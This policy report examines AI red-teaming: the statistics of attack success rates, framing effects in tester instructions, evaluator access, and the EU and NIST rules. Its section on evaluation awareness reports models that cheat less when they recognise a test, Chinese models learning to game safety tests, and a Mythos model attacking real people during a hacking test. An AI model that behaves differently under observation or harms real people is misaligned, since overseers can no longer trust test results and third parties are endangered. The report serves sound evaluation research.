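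The judge matters just as much. If a judge correctly flags a share T of the successful attacks and wrongly flags a share F of the failed ones, the expected rate is T × α + F × (1 − α). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of each model's replies. With 100 replies from each, the numbers work out like this:

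| | Harmful replies flagged, out of 50 | Harmless replies flagged, out of 50 | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 38 | 8 | 46% |
| Second model | 45 | 15 | 60% |

A reader would conclude that the first model is safer, although the only difference is the kind of mistake the judge makes. This has happened in one set of published results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite. A judge that followed fixed rules put the success rate at 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the replies, the figures were 64 and 36 per cent, which made Sonnet look safer.

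They also found that researchers often describe their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Without detailed records, it is often impossible to correct the numbers afterwards. This supports the Future of Life Institute's request that companies give the Commerce Department their raw data as well as their averages, since an official who receives only a rate cannot check it.

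### What a clean result supports

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9 per cent, and any higher rate would make it less likely. The 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is therefore about 1 per cent. When no attempt succeeds, this bound is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

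The ten employees who spend two days at a chat window make 500 attempts between them. If none succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.6 per cent. If a million users each made one attempt of the same kind, that bound would allow almost 6,000 successes.

Even that is too generous, because the employees' attempts are probably not independent. If they cover 20 topics with 25 attempts each and, as with model B, each topic either always works or never does, the 500 attempts provide only 20 independent pieces of evidence. The upper bound then rises to about 14 per cent.

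The bound also applies only to the kind of attempt the testers sampled. Three hundred unsuccessful attempts by office workers cannot be used to estimate what a chemist with a month to spare could do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends similar caution about trials with human participants, advising readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration and not about AI in general.

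The time skilled attackers need to get round a model's protections may be more informative than their success rate. The UK government announced in December 2025, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the institute's red-teamers had found a way round the protections of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. If the same experts had stopped after an hour, they might have reported a failure for the older model and a clean result for the newer one, even though neither was secure.

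### How instructions change what testers find

Testers' results also depend on what they are told to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the size of this effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Feffer also led the 2024 survey on whether red-teaming was security theatre.

The team reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of them with human testers and the rest automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and some never explained what would count as harmful. Two exercises could nominally test the same system for the same harm but give testers almost entirely different tasks.

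For the experiment, Feffer, Qian and colleagues took five real sets of instructions for human testers, including ones from Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. They had an AI model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. They then used the same model in place of human testers to produce 100 attacks from each version on each of five target models, or 22,500 in all. A different AI model judged the 20,812 usable replies.

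| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Name the harm broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without / with worked examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with an explicit definition of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The harm testers chose to look for typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as the choice of target model (1.31).

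These differences are big enough to affect whether a model passes. If a regulator set the pass mark at 16 per cent, the same models would on average pass with medium-length instructions and fail with short ones.

An AI model did the testing in this study, and people may respond to instructions differently. The researchers controlled the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original sets, so their apparent effects could be due to something else about those sets. All the measured factors together, including the target model, accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. Feffer and colleagues call a success rate without its instructions "uninterpretable", which is a little strong for differences of about two to seven percentage points. Their claim that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed" is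 better supported.

Testers who were given a definition of harm found less of it, though the statistical evidence for this effect is the weakest of the four. The researchers suggest that a formal definition may trigger safety refusals, which would be less of a problem with human testers. A law can still set clearer rules by defining failure for the people who judge the results, without requiring that the testers' instructions include the definition.

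### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in ordinary use. Recent models often recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic found in its own investigations that, of its recent models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the most aware of their situation. The blogger cheema (2026) discusses these investigations in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

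Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing safety tests to recognizing them at nearly the level of US models, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). The finding came from the lab Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

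A model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings to try to measure something closer to an effect on behaviour. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But as cheema objects, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell whether to trust the test results more or less. Anthropic had itself acknowledged, as a limitation of its August *Risk Report* (2026), that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

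Evidence on the direction of the effect is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the Fable 5.2 result suggests that an obvious test can make a model look much more honest than it is.

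Safety tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results, while telling it the wrong purpose made them substantially worse.

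The two findings may be compatible, because the line peralice added said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which strongly hints at its purpose. If they are, whether a model recognises a test matters less than whether it correctly guesses what the testers want to see.

Bad behaviour in a test deserves attention even when the model apparently believes its targets aren't real. During a hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers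 treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, whatever the model's reasoning about simulations.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour, and this weakens any rule that a company can satisfy by testing. Suppose a law allowed a model's release after it had refused 300 dangerous requests in a row. If the model behaves differently when a request looks like a test, the 1 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would not cover requests from ordinary users. Requiring 3,000 refusals would not help, because the additional requests would also look like tests.

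The EU's Code of Practice covers part of this problem by requiring testers to guard against models that deliberately underperform. The most direct check is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has started to track the difference. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests as one method alongside adversarial auditing and monitoring during training and deployment. But monitoring may become less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

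Outsiders can rarely compare tests with real use, because the developer holds the records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as one reason why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. The company wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's employees. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but the argument is sound. But most of these rules call for the test before release, when even an evaluator with full access has no records of public use because none exist yet.

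## Attempts to define the terms precisely

In February 2025, the EU adopted a law that defines red-teaming tightly enough to exclude a two-day exercise in which ten employees type prompts into a chat window. The law covers banks and other financial companies, not AI developers.

### How the EU tests its banks

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the rules for "threat-led penetration testing". This is red-teaming in the security sense, despite the name, because the test covers a whole company, including its people and procedures.

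The regulation's definition of "red team" would exclude almost nothing, because it means whoever carries out the test. The parent regulation, which the legal website Springlex (2025) reproduces, is more informative. It describes a test that "mimics the tactics, techniques and procedures of real-life threat actors" against a company's critical systems while they are running. Most of the precision comes from the steps a bank has to follow:

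1. The bank chooses which critical functions to test, such as payments, and a financial authority approves the choice.
2. An outside firm studies who might attack this particular bank and how, which typically takes about four weeks. The bank then picks at least three scenarios, of which only one may involve an invented threat.
3. For at least 12 weeks, the testers try to reach "flags", which are agreed objectives inside the bank's systems.
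4. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the testers and the bank's defenders replay it together.
5. The bank submits a repair plan. For each finding, the plan gives the cause, the proposed fix, the staff responsible and the risk of leaving the problem alone.

A bank that used all the time allowed would need roughly 60 weeks, without counting the time officials take to approve documents.

Only a small "control team" inside the bank knows about the test, because staff who were expecting an attack would be unusually alert. If a security analyst notices the intrusion, the control team stops the alarm from spreading and looks for a way to continue in secret. The test is risky because testers attack live systems and could crash a payment service or damage real data. The control team can suspend the test if that becomes likely.

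Testers who get stuck can ask for a "leg-up". If they cannot get past the bank's email filters, for example, the control team might give them a login to the internal network so that they can attempt the later stages. Otherwise, one strong outer defence could stop them from finding many weak ones behind it.

An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each. Together, they must have worked on five earlier assignments. A bank may use its own staff if the authority agrees, but it has to hire outsiders for every third test. Officials take part in every phase and can stop a bank from hiring unqualified testers.

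At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the bank ran the test properly, not that its defences are good. The regulation has no pass mark, and the bank proposes its own dates for repairs. Even under this law, then, supervisors must settle part of the fifth question, what follows from a failure.

The smallest permitted external team, working full-time for 12 weeks, would spend 180 person-days on the attack, compared with 20 for the ten employees using the chat window.

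### What would carry over to AI

Several of these rules don't depend on what the testers are attacking. An AI developer could also write down the testers' goals in advance, have an official approve the plan, and name someone responsible for fixing each fault. It could give testers a leg-up too. If they can't get past a chatbot's refusals in the time available, the developer could give them a version without refusals, and they would learn what a more patient attacker could eventually obtain.

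Some AI tests could be run in secret. After a model is released, testers could open ordinary accounts, ask for help with a cyberattack, and see whether the developer's misuse monitors detect the request. Secrecy is hardly possible before release, because the developer would know about the testing.

The bank rules also rely on a known target. A bank can identify its payment system and say what would count as breaking into it. A general chatbot, however, could help with thousands of harmful tasks, and much of the damage would happen elsewhere, such as in a laboratory or on another company's network.

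Banks' attackers are also better known. A threat intelligence firm can study gangs that have robbed other banks, but it would have far less evidence about people who might use a chatbot to make a pathogen. For self-replication, there is no human attacker to study, so the firm would have to invent almost every scenario.

The qualifications are the hardest part to copy, because they depend on an established profession. OpenAI first used external red-teamers on a major release in 2022, so few people could have five years' experience of such work. Copying the qualifications literally would favour cybersecurity professionals, who may know nothing about biological viruses. The bank rules allow less qualified testers in exceptional circumstances, but AI developers would need that exception most of the time.

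### Definitions proposed for AI

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complained of "a lack of clarity on how to define 'AI red teaming'" (quoted by Feffer and colleagues). Its own definition did little to clarify the term, because it covers both capability evaluations and safeguard tests and does not require anyone to play an adversary.

In an article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Geiger, a member of the Hacking Policy Council, and Chopra distinguished security testing from "guardrail hacking". They used that term for getting a model to break its developer's rules, for example by discriminating or making arithmetic errors. The distinction matters legally because neither the copyright exemption for good-faith security research nor a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information clearly covers guardrail hacking.

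This distinction helps in deciding who needs legal protection, but it doesn't show when testers are imitating an attacker. Someone who poses as a terrorist to get a recipe for nerve gas is hacking guardrails and also playing an adversary. Hidden instructions that make an AI assistant leak a customer's emails are both a security problem and a guardrail failure.

The glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* separates tests by method. It defines red-teaming as a "structured adversarial exercise" in which people or automated agents try to elicit "harmful, unsafe, or policy-violating behavior". Unlike a benchmark, such an exercise is meant to find the worst a model might do. The glossary also warns about "evals", industry shorthand that usually means benchmarks but sometimes includes red-teaming and studies with people. A company that says its model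 "passed its evals" could therefore mean any of these.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, uses the term red-teaming more narrowly, as another name for safeguard testing. Its best-practice document on evaluations excludes "safeguard or 'red-team testing'", which it describes as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities".

The last two definitions make adversarial testing a requirement again, after Biden's order had made it optional. But ten employees trying to trick a chatbot are being adversarial, and a one-page plan would give the exercise some structure. A better definition can clarify what kind of test a company ran, but it can't ensure that the company ran it well.

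### Specifying the test

Some researchers have concentrated on the details of an exercise instead of the meaning of "red-teaming". The question bank by Feffer and colleagues has more than a dozen main questions to answer before, during and after red-teaming. Before starting, organisers should state what level of risk they would accept and whether anyone could reproduce the exercise. During it, they should consider whether the testers' resources match the adversary's. Afterwards, they should record who will fix the problems, how anyone will check the fixes, and how much time, computing and money the exercise used.

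Hoda Heidari, a co-author of the paper, presented a version of these questions at a February 2024 workshop meant to help NIST write its guidelines. She also asked who could verify the testers' reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University, which hosted the event, participants wanted a "functional definition" of red-teaming, although some panellists were still asking whether it had to be adversarial.

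The question bank doesn't specify which answers are good enough. A company could run the two-day test, answer every question honestly, and admit that its employees' resources were nothing like a criminal gang's. That disclosure would be useful, but it wouldn't improve the test.

CSET made more specific recommendations after its workshop. It wanted testers to examine whole systems as well as bare models, repeat exercises regularly, and supplement them with releases to small groups of users. It also suggested listing what a model is allowed to do, instead of everything it must not do. If a pharmacy chatbot may discuss only opening hours and prescriptions, an answer about anything else would be a failure. This would make failure easy to define for a narrow product, but a general chatbot is useful because its uses are not limited to a list.

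CSET also proposed measuring "edit distance", the amount of text that differs between two prompts. If testers have to change three words of a forbidden request to get past an old model's refusals and 60 words to get past a new model's, the new model's protections may well be stronger. However, edit distance is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because a three-word change can take weeks to discover, while an attacker can paste in a 60-word trick from a website in seconds.

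### How much access evaluators need

The EU's Code of Practice calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to make this measurable. They separate three things that "access" can mean: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They propose three levels of access, which they think match three standards in the Code.

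| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the replies | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to words | Substantial | A model with significantly greater capabilities | State of the art |
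| AL3 | See all the internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results | More innovative methods |

More access mainly reduces false negatives, in which evaluators miss a model's dangerous capability. It can also reduce false alarms, because evaluators with more time can rerun a surprising test. Evaluators often get days instead of weeks. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

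Access also creates security risks. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design that competitors would like to know, and a malicious evaluator could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to plan a real cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. These measures take staff time, which is scarce just before a release.

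The levels would let a regulator replace the word "appropriate" with a requirement an evaluator could check. But Charnock and colleagues based them on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, and did not measure how many more dangers evaluators find at each level. A rule requiring AL2 would make access more consistent, but no one would know how much safer it made the models.

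### What happened to NIST's guidelines

In January 2025, the month Trump revoked Biden's order, NIST published the second draft of the guidelines the order had commissioned, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* gave 15 March as the deadline for public comment, nearly two months after the revocation.

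The draft separates two tests that the order had combined. Developers should first evaluate a model's capabilities on tasks relevant to misuse, adjusting prompts, tools and training to get its best performance. Separately, they should use red-teaming to find out "whether threat actors could bypass model or system safeguards", so the term here means testing safeguards against a particular kind of attacker. Elsewhere, the draft uses "cybersecurity red teams" for people who test how easily someone could steal the model.

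NIST's advice on the safeguard test covers most of the five questions. NIST recommends that the red team have a clear task, a measure of success chosen in advance, and some independence from the developer. The developer should compare the team's skills, time and resources with a real attacker's and compensate for any gap, much as a leg-up does in a bank test. For example, if a criminal gang would have six months and the testers have six weeks, the developer could give the testers extra access or split a hard task into easier parts.

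The think tank IAPS had asked NIST for something similar, namely guidance on threat modelling and on "adversary simulation", in which testers imitate persistent, well-funded attackers. NIST warned that realistic imitation can be dangerous or unethical. For example, testers should not make a nerve agent to find out whether a chatbot helps. It therefore allowed safer substitute tasks, provided they are at least as easy as the real one. Testers who fail at an easier task would probably fail at the real one too, but they would learn little about the real one from failing at a harder task.

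The draft is less precise about failure. Under its voluntary recommendations, a company chooses its own tolerance for risk and should consider changing or delaying the release if it cannot manage a risk adequately.

Ten months later, NIST (2025) used the term differently in a report on a pilot programme for testing AI applications, where red-teaming evaluates "whether applications adhere to guardrails in response to adversarial prompting or stress testing". The red-teamers tried to get a television guide to reveal plot twists, a meal planner to suggest ingredients the user was allergic to, and a travel planner to invent landmarks. The plot twists stood in for private or dangerous information.

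An application could also fail by withholding something it was allowed to share. Few other definitions count excessive caution as a failure, though it is a common complaint about chatbots. NIST had defined the guardrails for each task in advance, but the people assessing the conversations could not always tell whether an application had broken one. In one set of 741 judgments, they marked 111 "unable to determine".

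The pilot also shows why the kinds of test need different names. NIST tested each application with fixed prompts, red-teaming and "field testing", in which people used it normally. On a risk scale that goes up to 10, one meal planner scored 6.3 with fixed prompts, 3.4 in red-teaming and 2.8 in field testing. For one television guide the order was reversed, at 2.3, 3.6 and 4.3. The comparison is rough because the scores for red-teaming and field testing include the testers' own opinions. Still, if a company could call any of the three tests "red-teaming", it could choose the one that made its product look safest.

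NIST's definitions therefore agree only in part:

| Source | Must testers imitate a particular attacker? | What they test | Would the ten employees' two-day test fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's general security glossary | Yes | An organisation's defences | No |
| NIST's draft on misuse | Yes | Safeguards against misuse | No, because it has no chosen attacker or measure of success |
| NIST's pilot report | No | Whether an application keeps to set guardrails | Yes, if the company wrote down the guardrails first |

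NIST's newer documents concentrate on other methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft about benchmarks and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *New Report* introduced a publication on statistical models for analysing benchmark results. A NIST report on monitoring AI systems after release (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) described the field's common terminology as "nascent". The March 2026 update of Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still called the misuse guidelines a draft.

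### The order's reporting clause, rewritten

Biden's order required companies to report a model's "performance in relevant AI red-team testing" and to describe their safety measures. The following version covers all five questions. The separation of the two tests comes from NIST, the 20 working days from the EU's Code, and the repair plan from the bank rules.

1. A company developing a model above the computing threshold must report the results of a capability evaluation for biological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. It must also report a red-team test for each of the first three. If it has not run a test, it must report that and explain why.
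2. The company must test the version it intends to release. It must remove the safeguards for the capability evaluation and leave them on for the red-team test.
3. A red-team test is one in which people imitate an adversary whom the company has described in advance. The description must cover who the adversary is, what they want, and their skills, money, time and access.
4. Each red team must include at least three people who are financially independent of the company and have relevant expertise. They must have at least 20 working days and as much access as the adversary would have.
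5. Before each test, the company must tell the government what result would count as a failure.
6. Within 30 days of a failure, the company must report its cause, the planned fix, the person responsible, and the date of a repeat test.

The clause only covers collecting information because that is what the Defense Production Act let Biden do. Congress could also bar the company from releasing the model until it passes the repeat test.

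The table shows how the new wording would treat several exercises that fitted the order's definition of red-teaming.

| Exercise | Under the rewritten clause |
|---|---|
| Ten employees at a chat window for two days | Excluded, because it has no outsiders, no described adversary, too little time and no criterion for failure |
| A fixed set of hacking questions | Not red-teaming, but could form part of the capability evaluation |
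| The public event at DEF CON | Excluded, because participants had 50 minutes each and no adversary to imitate |
| Comparing a model's ratings of the same CV under different names | Not red-teaming, and discrimination would need a rule of its own |
| OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 with more than 50 experts | Excluded as far as it used early versions of the model |

The company with ten employees could still run its test and release the model, but it would have to tell the government that it had done no red-teaming and explain why.

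### The costs of precision

A strict clause that excludes early tests, such as OpenAI's, could encourage companies to spend their money on testing the final version, which leaves them less time to fix what the testers find. A government could reduce this problem by letting companies submit early tests as additional evidence.

Precise rules can also keep requiring methods after they stop working. The bank regulation and the rewritten clause mostly avoid this by setting the testers' time, qualifications and paperwork but letting them choose their attacks. The clause's numbers could still become outdated, since 20 days may be far too long for an automated test or too short for a new kind of risk. Lawmakers should therefore put such numbers in a regulation that an agency can change, not in the statute.

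A list of dangers directs testers towards whatever is on it. CSET points out that a company planning a red-teaming exercise is predicting how its model will affect the world, and will miss anything it fails to predict. The rewritten clause would make this worse by requiring testers to follow a described adversary. One remedy is to reserve part of the time for open-ended testing. Another is to ask red-teamers whether they produced harmful results outside their assigned task, as NIST did in its pilot.

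If the law protected only "red-teaming" and defined it narrowly, as imitating an attacker, someone who tested a hiring system for discrimination might lose protection. Geiger and Chopra's concern is a good reason for the law to protect both kinds of testing by name.

Cost is another concern. Three red teams, each with three outsiders working for 20 days, would need 180 working days. At a hypothetical $2,000 a day, they would cost $360,000, not including the capability evaluations or the company's own staff time. That is 0.07 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, but 7 per cent for one that earns $5 million.

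The bank rules deal with this mainly by exempting smaller companies. A payment company, for instance, is normally covered only if it handles more than €150 billion of transactions a year. Companies in the same group that share computer systems can also take a joint test if that saves money without making the test weaker. Small AI developers that build on the same model could share a test of that model, although each would still have to check its own filters.

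For the largest developers, these costs are small compared with the benefit of knowing what a reported test involved. The shortage of qualified testers is a more serious objection. If a dozen companies each needed nine independent specialists for every major model, they would compete for the same people, and the minimum might have to start lower.

### What the rules have adopted

The EU's Code has adopted the most of these proposals. Its Appendix 3 sets expectations for testers' skills, time and access, and companies have to assess a model both with and without its safeguards, much as CSET recommended. But the Code does not define "appropriate" access. The access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues are one way to interpret the word, though companies are not required to use them.

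Neither Trump's June 2026 order nor the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois require companies to answer the question bank or use the 2026 glossary. The state laws never use the word "red-teaming", so they don't have to define it. NIST's draft came closest to having legal force, because Biden's order had linked companies' reports to NIST's guidance, but Trump revoked that order before NIST had finished the guidelines.
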